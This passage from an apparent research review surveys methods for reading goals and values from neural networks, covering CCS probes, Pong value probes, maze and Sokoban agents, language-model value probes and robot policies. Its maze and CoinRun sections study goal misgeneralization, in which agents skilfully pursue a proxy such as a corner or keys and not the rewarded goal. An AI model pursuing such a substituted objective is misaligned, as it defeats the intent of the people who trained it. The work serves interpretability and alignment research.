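The same weakness had already appeared with language models. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve the best possible CCS loss using any yes-or-no feature of the questions, by reporting the feature for the "Yes" text and its opposite for the "No" text. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so they tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked it about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly.

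Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why prominent features win. Let *X* and *Y* be the readings of the two texts along some direction, each adjusted to average zero. The variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*)

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which is what the confidence part of the CCS loss rewards. The last is large and positive when the readings have opposite signs, which is what the consistency part rewards. A direction along which the two texts differ strongly will therefore do well whatever it represents.

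Their remedy is to group pairs with similar activations into clusters and adjust each cluster separately so that it averages zero. With random words in the prompts, this raised CCS's accuracy on the language model Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe.

Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation would probably not fix the Pong probe as it stands. The method clusters on the average of the two texts in a pair. Truth flips between the texts, so it cancels out of the average and survives the adjustment. But the ball's side also flips between the two players' views, so it would cancel out and survive along with value. A researcher would have to group the screens by the ball's known position instead. Dumas and colleagues think this might be feasible in Pong, where the distracting features are obvious, but difficult in a richer game without some supervision.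 They had tried the simpler normalisation from the original CCS method, but never tested their version thoroughly.

More recent methods have not solved the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave language models political statements to classify as factually correct or not. Most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier tasks, only sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method should give these judgements middling scores, but the methods tested did significantly worse on this mixture than on ordinary datasets. An even rally in Pong is a similar case, since the right answer lies in the middle.

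### What the labels assume

The supervised probe's success in the policy network is weaker evidence than it looks, because its labels came from a value network that mostly detected whether the ball had passed a paddle. Anything that detects a ball behind a paddle could reproduce most of those labels, and the ball is visible on the screen. Dumas and colleagues report neither of the usual baselines, a probe on the raw input and one on an untrained network.

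They could have used actual results as labels instead. Suppose rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. A moment 60 steps before a won point then gets the label 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, and a moment 60 steps before a lost point gets −0.55. Similar rallies can end either way, so a probe fitted to many of them learns to predict their average label, which is what a value estimate should be.

Robert Klassert, another of the four researchers, proposed labels of this kind in notes on single-player games, where there is no opponent's view to compare. A commenter replied that using the true reward felt like "cheating". The aim was to learn what the agent expected and wanted, and results only show what happened. The objection is sound if the probe is meant to reveal an objective, since a probe fitted to points scored could work just as well on an agent trained to lose. Using the value network's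 outputs avoids part of this problem because they are predictions, but they come from another network and predict a reward that the researchers chose.

Klassert's notes also contain an idea that needs no reward. Add random noise to the agent's actions and fit a second probe for the value of playing in that noisy way. If the agent is good at pursuing its objective, its own play should be worth at least as much as the noisy version:

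*v*(*s*) − *v*_noisy(*s*) ≥ 0

This rule could in principle separate seeking from avoiding, which the Pong loss cannot, because reversing the sign of both probes would break it. But other quantities might satisfy the rule too, such as a count of balls returned, since noise makes an agent return fewer balls as well as win fewer points. Hänni had noticed a similar limit when considering how to find a model's preferences between gambles. The relations that expected utility must satisfy also hold for the expected value of any other quantity. The Pong project ended before the group got to single-player games.

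### Whether a policy needs a value

The search relied on the assumption that a network has to represent value to act well. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To act perfectly, the policy network only needs to retain whether the current part is good. The value under perfect play depends on how many parts are left. With nine parts left, the value is the same whether the current part is good or bad, so knowing it would not help the agent decide.

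A network trained only to act can still hold information about value. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on 16 video games and measured how much information their activations held about future reward. When the policy and value networks were separate, the policy network held 37% more of this information than a shared network did, even though it wasn't trained to predict value.

The reason seems to be that the agents saw different screens. The value network's estimates affect which actions training reinforces, and so which situations the agent gets into. With separate networks, the screens contained more information about future reward, and the policy network extracted about the same fraction of it as before. A supervised value probe can therefore succeed on a policy network because the screen is informative, even if the network does not use value. In Pong, the policy network has to track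 the ball to return it, and the ball's position also helps predict who will win the point.

### Value in a language model's own activations

Two 2026 studies, both on a much larger scale, used outcome labels to read value from the network that acts. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. PPO normally needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. They replaced it with a linear probe on the language model's activations, combined with measures of the model's uncertainty about each word.

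For each response, the probe's target is the average reward of the model's *other* responses to the same question, so the probe cannot succeed just by checking that response. If five of eight responses are correct, the target for a correct one is 4/7, or 0.57. The probe was often more accurate than a separately trained value network, but it had the advantage of access to a response, while that network was given only the question. In full training runs on maths, models trained with the probe averaged 50.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a separate value network that also had access to the responses.

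Using outcome labels for training is legitimate here because Choi and colleagues want to predict reward and do not claim to have found what the model pursues. Their probe may largely be measuring how difficult a question is for the model.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried to show that such information matters to the model. They trained a two-layer probe to predict whether an answer would be correct, and found that it worked nearly as well with less than 1% of a layer's activations as with all of them. Before the model had written anything, these probes ranked a question it would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by question length alone gave 62%, and for one of the four models it beat the probe on both sets of questions. Much like the ball's position for the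 Pong agent, question length is visible in the input and predicts success fairly well.

Xu and colleagues then set the most important 1% of activations in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing a random 1% made little difference. They also tested recall of facts, but only for one layer, and recall accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. Xu and colleagues call the maths result preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may overlap with unusually large ones. Deleting those could disrupt reasoning regardless of what they represent. Raising or lowering the estimate slightly would be a more informative test, because it could show whether the model changes its approach, for example by abandoning a line of reasoning that the edited activations indicate is likely to fail.

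## Maze and Sokoban agents: finding the target and the plan

In Pong, returning the ball and winning points nearly always go together, so we can't tell from an agent's play which of the two it pursues. Such goals are easier to separate in a maze, because researchers can train an agent with the reward in one place and then move the reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The agent sees a small colour picture of the whole maze and moves one step at a time. It learns through PPO, like the Pong agent, and is rewarded only for reaching the cheese. In the first experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and navigated skilfully to the corner. They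 call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger, an alignment researcher, with the idea for this kind of test and uses its own version of the maze.

Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. For a path τ and a possible reward *R*, Bayes' rule gives

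P(*R* | τ) ∝ P(τ | *R*) · P(*R*)

In a training maze, a path to the corner also reaches the cheese, so "reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" explain the agent's path equally well. In a test maze, the cheese is elsewhere, so a path to the corner is evidence for "reach the corner". Other goals may still fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point this out for a second game, CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent that runs past a moved coin could be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end, although further tests supported "move right".

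In CoinRun, the policy and the value estimate also learned different substitutes for the coin, a direction for the policy and a location for the value estimate. A researcher who used this agent's value estimates as labels, as Dumas and colleagues did in Pong, could therefore look for a goal that the policy did not have.

### Cheese or corner?

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 maze agents with the cheese placed at random in a top-right region, which ranged from 1×1 squares for one agent to 15×15 for another. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in new mazes, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

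In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with a 5×5 region. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

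Three distances helped predict the agent's choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, which closes 38% of the gap between always guessing "cheese" and perfect prediction.

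Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They also suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, because straight-line distance matters even though the agent can't walk through walls. The evidence for this claim is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and Mini and colleagues are themselves cautious about that distance. The statistics would also fit a single criterion that weighs closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner.

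### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid covering the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is.

To check that the agent uses the 11 channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, this replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square 11% of the time, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, but also some other information.

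A stricter control gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the cheese channels changed the move probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was somewhere random. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. Small averages are expected because most squares offer no real choice between routes, but over two thirds of the cheese channels' effect appeared even when the cheese had not moved.

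Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. They set a single point in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored these edits by the probability of following the shortest path to the chosen square, averaged over its steps:

score = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₜ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of *t* steps. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Because these are averages per step, they make the control look better than it is. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse goes straight to the square only 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time, though it may still get there with pauses or detours.

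Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in the channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. An imaginary cheese thus has the same limited pull as a real one, because the edit changes where the network places the cheese but not how the cheese competes with the corner.

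### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors, like the skill vector for chess models. The *cheese vector* is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without it. The *top-right vector* is the difference between the network's activations for a maze altered to have a path into the top-right corner and its activations for the original maze.

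| | Cheese vector | Top-right vector |
|---|---|---|
| Added | No effect on cheese-seeking | Mouse more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtracted | Mouse much less likely to head for the cheese | No drop in corner-seeking |
| Use in another maze | Works if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position | Often works |

The two also work together: subtracting one while adding the other made the mouse ignore the cheese and go further into the corner.

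Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese from view, although they found at least one maze where the two differ. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, it should instead work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should make the mouse keener to reach the cheese.

They suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of going to the corner, which would make the vector closer to a goal. But the vector comes from adding a path to the maze, so it may only make the network respond as though a path were there. That would explain why subtracting it does nothing, since the original maze has no such path to remove. It would also explain why the vector transfers so well, because the corner stays in the same place in mazes of the same size while the cheese moves. To separate the explanations, a researcher could add the vector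 in mazes that already have a path to the corner. It should still draw the agent more strongly to the corner if it raises priority, but have little effect if it only represents the presence of a path.

### Comparing agents with different goals

Colognese and Jozdien compared what probes could read from agents with different goals. They expected an agent to keep information about its own target in its middle and later layers, where they thought it selects its actions, and to lose information about objects it does not need.

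In their first experiment, probes for the cheese's location scored higher in those layers of an agent trained to find cheese anywhere than in an agent trained to reach the top-right corner or an untrained network. In the second, they added a red gem to the mazes. The locations of the cheese and the mouse were still easy to read in the cheese-seeking agent, but the gem's location was about as hard to read as in an untrained network. The gem's location was also harder to read from the picture itself, so part of its low score is unrelated to the agent's goal.

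They turned this into a simple detection method. They recorded the activations in 1,500 mazes, fit a probe for each object, and predicted that the agent was pursuing the object with the highest score. The method correctly predicted cheese over gem. But it needs a list of possible targets, and it can't detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, which Langosco and colleagues' first agent had learned, because probes could read that location from every network tested.

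Colognese and Jozdien first described probe scores as a measure of *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. They withdrew this after a commenter pointed out that it contradicts the data processing inequality:

I(cheese; activations) ≤ I(cheese; picture)

If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 64 squares, its location carries 6 bits of information, and the picture already contains all 6. As with AlphaZero's board, later layers can make the location easier to read but can't add information about it. The comparison between agents still holds after this correction, but a low score for the gem no longer shows that the network has discarded information about it.

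### Where the target is and what makes it the target

All these experiments locate the target in the current maze, but the target's location is a fact about the scene, like the square a knight stands on. An objective also includes whatever makes one object the target rather than another, and Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment shows how we can know the location without knowing that.

An agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. In mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it then went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way, so it had mostly learned to pursue the colour.

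Suppose that two agents mark the target with a signal on each square:

signal = *a* · yellow + *b* · line

where "yellow" and "line" are 1 if the object on the square has that property and 0 if not. Agent A has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, and agent B has the reverse.

| Object | Signal in agent A | Signal in agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yellow gem | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Red line | 0.1 | 0.9 |

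In the training mazes, a probe would find the target perfectly in both agents, and editing the signal would redirect both. Yet one agent seeks yellow things and the other seeks lines. They differ in the weights *a* and *b*, which stay the same from maze to maze. The difference is visible in the signal only in mazes that separate the two properties.

Colognese and Jozdien similarly distinguish between the cheese's location, which an agent needs to know and which changes from maze to maze, and the information it needs to recognise cheese. They expect the changing information to be easier to detect.

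### Trying to subtract an objective

If the criterion is in the weights, changing the reward and retraining the agent should reveal it. Jozdien describes attempts to do this in *Trying to isolate objectives*. The first attempt trained an agent on reward A until it had learned its environment well, then trained it further on an unrelated reward B. Since the agent had already learned the environment, the further change in its weights might mainly reflect a change in its objective.

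This assumes that the agent works out its actions from separate stores of knowledge and goals. Jozdien thought it more likely that training on B also changes the agent's habits of action directly. Training may also change what the agent represents in detail, and the weight changes alone don't show which of these effects each one has.

The next attempt was to subtract the change from the original agent:

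*M** = *M*_A − (*M*_B − *M*_A)

where *M*_A and *M*_B are the weights after training on each reward. If the change added a desire for B, the new agent might avoid B. Subtracting so many weights at once damages an agent's skills, so Jozdien then retrained it briefly. It showed no tendency to avoid B.

Jozdien concludes that reversing a change in the weights does not necessarily reverse the goal. For example, suppose an agent's attraction to gems is the product of two weights in successive layers. Both start at 0.1, and training on gems raises them to 1.1, so the attraction rises from 0.01 to 1.21. Subtracting the change of 1.0 from each original weight gives −0.9, but the product of the two is +0.81, so the agent still seeks gems.

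Jozdien proposes training copies of an agent on many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, in the hope that everything except the objective cancels out. The post reports no test of this. A commenter observed that chess and Go are awkward places to look for an objective because their rules fix it, and suggested chess with varying rules instead. That would allow researchers to run the comparison that is only hypothetical in the losing-chess example with two heads.

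### Readable plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well without a search program. The agent's network has three layers that run three times before each move and keep their activations from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the 8×8 grid.

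Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. They needed only the 32 activations for each square, so the network stores its plan square by square. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

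The plan also improves with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five moves before acting, the probes' predictions became more accurate as the network kept running. Planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped an obvious route that was blocked or switched a box to a different target. By comparison, Leela's look-ahead was visible only in selected puzzles, and only in the squares of a few later moves.

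To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" direction to the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Route edited | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
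|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The probe's directions still did much better in every layer. In each success, the agent took a worse route but still put every box on a target, so Bush and colleagues had changed its plan but not its goal.

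### The weights that start a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how another network of the same design builds its plans and found that they did not need probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned routes directly, so activity on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Eight others mainly mark the locations of targets, boxes and the agent.

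When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the 59 route channels' memory of earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for editing along a probe's direction. For the agent's own route, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and editing along a probe's direction worked in 20.7%.

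They then examined the weights that connect the picture of the board to the route channels. Some of these weights start a route forward from a box, and others start one backward from a target. Further weights extend each route one square at a time, and negative signals stop it at walls and at the target. When a route runs into an obstacle, the negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

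These weights come closer to a criterion than anything in the maze studies. A target square affects this network because its colour in the picture starts a route that ends there, and the account doesn't require a number for how good it is to have a box on a target. Taufeeque and colleagues also improved the agent by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let it solve a 40×40 level although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

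The Sokoban researchers did not try to change the goal in the same way. If the agent treats a square as a target because certain weights respond to its colour, rewiring those weights to respond to a mark on another square should make the agent push boxes there instead. This might not work, because other parts of the network also use the target's location, and 21 channels have no clear interpretation. The training levels could not show whether it would work, because they all had the same goal.

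### A goal written in the prompt

A researcher can give a language model its goal as text but still not know whether the model has adopted it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and told it to move from the square marked A to the square marked G in as few steps as possible (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, February 2026).

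Probes were trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to classify a square, given its coordinates, as agent, goal, wall or empty. On 11×11 grids, a two-layer probe got 75.7% of squares right and a linear one 39.1%. The two-layer probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on 15×15 grids, but its predictions for walls were much less precise.

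Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. Their linear probe could not have read most maps in any form, however. It scores each kind of square *k* at coordinates (*x*, *y*) as

score = *w*ₖ · **h** + *a*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ*y* + *c*ₖ

where **h** stands for the activations. For a given grid, *w*ₖ · **h** is a fixed number, so each score is a tilted plane, and each kind of square can come out on top in only one unbroken region. Such a probe cannot draw scattered walls. A separate linear probe for each square, as in the Othello studies, would be a fairer test.

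The map also became harder to read after the model had reasoned about its move, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, while accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were only weakly readable both before and after the reasoning. The best probe recovered the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues next tested whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the grid decoded from the model. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. The evidence would be stronger with a control, because two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so many wrong moves would also count as right on a map with random errors.

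Editing the model's activations was much harder than reading them. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in the text and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but at the position just before the answer, this is nearly the same as copying in the altered run's answer.

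A behavioural test gave the best hint of a competing goal. Arghal and colleagues added a key to grids that had no locked door, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's wasted moves, 75% went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in an agent trained to open chests where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although only chests earned a reward. A probe that finds the square marked G would not have predicted either detour.

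### Robots that encode an instruction and ignore it

The gap between the target that can be read from a network and the one it pursues is widest in *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026). Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested four networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In each scene, they changed only the object named in the instruction, choosing another that was visible and within reach, so "pick up the ketchup" might become "pick up the milk".

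| Setting | Network | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In π0.5 and GR00T, linear probes nevertheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly. But the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction, where only the object's name changed, so a program that looked up that word would score 100%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not test whether the models use the information.

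The networks respond somewhat to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, all four completed the original task less often. But in the same set of simulated tasks, the robots still completed it between 49% and 87% of the time.

The likely cause resembles the maze agent's training with cheese in the corner. Many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one task, so a network can learn to recognise the scene and do the task usually paired with it. Before π0.5 was fine-tuned on robot tasks, it had similar activations for instructions that named the same object. After fine-tuning, its intermediate layers had similar activations for instructions given in the same scene. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this change causes the failure.

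Their probes can identify the object the instruction names, but using them to predict which object the robot would reach for would give the wrong answer in at least 87% of the trials. The object the robot used to pick up in that scene would be a much better predictor.

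## Why an objective may be harder to find than a board

Jiang and colleagues could read the named object from a robot's network because they changed the object from trial to trial. The robot's habit of reaching for the usual object stayed the same, so their probes could not have found it. Boards may be easier to find than objectives for the same reason, because a board changes with every move while an objective usually stays fixed. Other explanations are that researchers have no correct answers to check against, that many goals would produce the same moves, that the tools are too new, or that many networks have no objective to find. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different experimental results.

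### A probe needs something that varies

A linear probe learns by comparing inputs with different labels. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 chess positions, 30,000 of which have a white knight on f3. If those positions are labeled 1 and the rest 0, the label's variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probe can be trained on differences in activations between the two groups. Now suppose the researcher relabels each position 1 if the network is trying to win and 0 if it is trying to lose. If the network always tries to win, every label is 1, the variance is 0, and there is no second group to compare.

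The usual probe score, *r*², is calculated by dividing the probe's squared errors by the label's variation around its average. If the label is always 1, that variation is 0 and the score is undefined. The probe can make no errors by always outputting 1, whatever the activations, so it would do equally well on an untrained network. Garg's scale measures how much of the gap between a simple baseline and a perfect score a probe covers. It is also undefined here, because the baseline is already perfect.

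Most other methods also rely on contrast. A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so anything present in both cancels out. Laurito and colleagues' normalisation gives each cluster of activations a mean of zero, which removes any constant before the search begins.

Searching without labels has the same limit. In a game where points are rare, most moves earn a reward of 0, and a probe that always outputs 0 satisfies the Bellman equation *v*(*s*) = *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) on all of those moves. In notes for the Pong project, which appear under Dumas and colleagues' post, Klassert proposes penalising this solution by adding a term equal to minus the variance of the probe's outputs. This makes sense when searching for value, which should vary, but it would also push the search away from an objective that stays the same.

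The goal-like quantities that researchers have found with probes do vary.

| Quantity | Varies between inputs? | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Player's rating in chess imitators | Yes | Linear probe |
| Preferred corner in Othello | Yes | Linear probe |
| Location of the cheese | Yes | Probe and pictures of activations |
| Planned route in Sokoban | Yes | Linear probe, then individual channels |
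| Leela's preference for safe moves | Not known | Working backwards from the move probabilities |
| What starts a route at a Sokoban target | No | Tracing weights |
| KataGo's weight on the margin | No | Reading the search program |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe could not have found the fixed quantities even if another method could have read them easily. A quantity that varies and is readable may also have little effect on behavior, as with the robots' instructions, which were almost perfectly readable but mostly didn't change what the robots did when they were varied.

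A researcher could test whether the objective is hard to find because it never changes by training one network on both Hex and Misère Hex, where the chain that wins in Hex loses. An extra input would indicate which game the network is playing, similar to KataGo's rule inputs. A probe could easily read that input, so its success would prove little. The researcher would instead edit activations in the middle layers and check whether the network starts to play the other game well. If no edit achieved this, the objective's constancy would not be the main obstacle to finding it.

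An edit that worked on a network trained to play two games would be harder to apply to an ordinary network with a single goal. The two-game network has to keep track of which game it is playing, but the ordinary network does not need to represent its goal separately, because training can build the goal into all of its weights.

### No answer key

Researchers can use the rules of a game to work out the correct board after any legal sequence of moves, even one nobody has played, but they have no equivalent way to work out a network's objective. The nearest substitute is the reward, which would have given the wrong answer for Langosco and colleagues' maze agent. The agent was rewarded for reaching cheese but learned to go to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Moving the cheese revealed this, but a researcher has to think of each alternative objective before testing for it.

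Labelling the target by where the agent ends up has a different problem, because agents make mistakes. A mouse that walks into a dead end may have been heading there, or it may have misjudged the maze. A commenter on Dumas and colleagues' post observed that working out what a system wants may also require working out what it believes.

Hänni's proposal to search for relations instead of labels removes the need for known answers only if nothing other than the objective satisfies those relations. In Pong, the direction of the ball also satisfied them.

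Researchers could get reliable labels from networks whose objective they built themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and four co-authors, mentions one candidate, TreeQN, which evaluates actions partly by running a tree search over its own predicted states. Its designers therefore know where the comparison takes place. One team could build many such networks with different goals and reveal half of the goals to a second team, which would try to identify the rest from activations and weights. If the second team failed even with those labels, missing labels would not be the main problem. Even if it succeeded, its method might fail on networks that developed their own way of choosing actions.

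### Many rewards fit the same moves

Even a complete record of how an agent behaves leaves its reward open. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add certain bonuses and penalties without changing the best policy. The designer gives every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

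*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. This is called *reward shaping*.

Suppose a chess player is three pawns ahead and can either agree to a draw or sacrifice the queen and then give checkmate. A win is worth 1 and a draw 0. There are three states: before the sacrifice, after it, and the end of the game. Let the potential be the material balance, which is +3 before the sacrifice and −6 after it, and set it to 0 at the end of the game. With γ = 1, the rewards become:

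| Step | Original reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the queen | 0 | −6 − 3 = −9 | −9 |
| Give checkmate | +1 | 0 − (−6) = +6 | +7 |
| Agree to a draw | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |

The sacrifice and checkmate now earn −9 + 7 = −2 instead of 1, and the draw earns −3 instead of 0. The sacrifice is still better by 1, so the program plays the same moves as before, though someone who saw only the new rewards might think it puts a high value on its queen.

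The potentials of intermediate positions cancel out along any line of play, leaving only −Φ of the starting position. Every option from that position therefore loses the same 3 points. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, sets out the general proof. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total reward for taking action *a* and playing perfectly afterwards. It satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

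where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(*s*′) on the right, gives

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R* + *F* + γ max (*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))]

This is the same equation for the new rewards, with *Q* − Φ in place of *Q*. Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action, the ranking of actions does not change.

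Klassen also shows that if the potential of each position is its value under perfect play, the value under the new rewards is 0 everywhere. In the example, both positions before the end have a value of 1, so the sacrifice and the checkmate each earn 0 and the draw earns −1. The best move always earns 0, and a mistake earns minus the value it loses. A perfect value estimate for these rewards would be constant, so a probe would have nothing to read. Another network could play the same moves and have an estimate of its chance of winning that a probe could easily read.

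Most other changes to the reward may alter the best policy. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal but no penalty for going back, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. The bicycle can then earn more by riding back and forth forever than by finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that only potentials and positive rescaling of the reward are certain to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

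This ambiguity is mostly harmless for predicting moves, because the shaped rewards lead to the same moves even if the rules change. It is more of a problem for someone looking inside a network, who does not know which of these quantities to look for.

### Reversing the goal and the planner together

Shaped rewards at least agree about which moves are good. If the agent's competence is also unknown, two explanations of the same moves can involve opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward into a policy. They define −*p* as the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. It follows that

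(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

In the chess example, the reward is 1 for the sacrifice and 0 for the draw, so a planner that maximizes total reward will sacrifice the queen. If the reward's sign is flipped, the totals become −1 and 0, and a planner that minimizes total reward will also sacrifice the queen. As with the two value heads in losing chess, we cannot tell from the moves whether a player wants to win and always chooses the best move for that goal, or wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for that goal.

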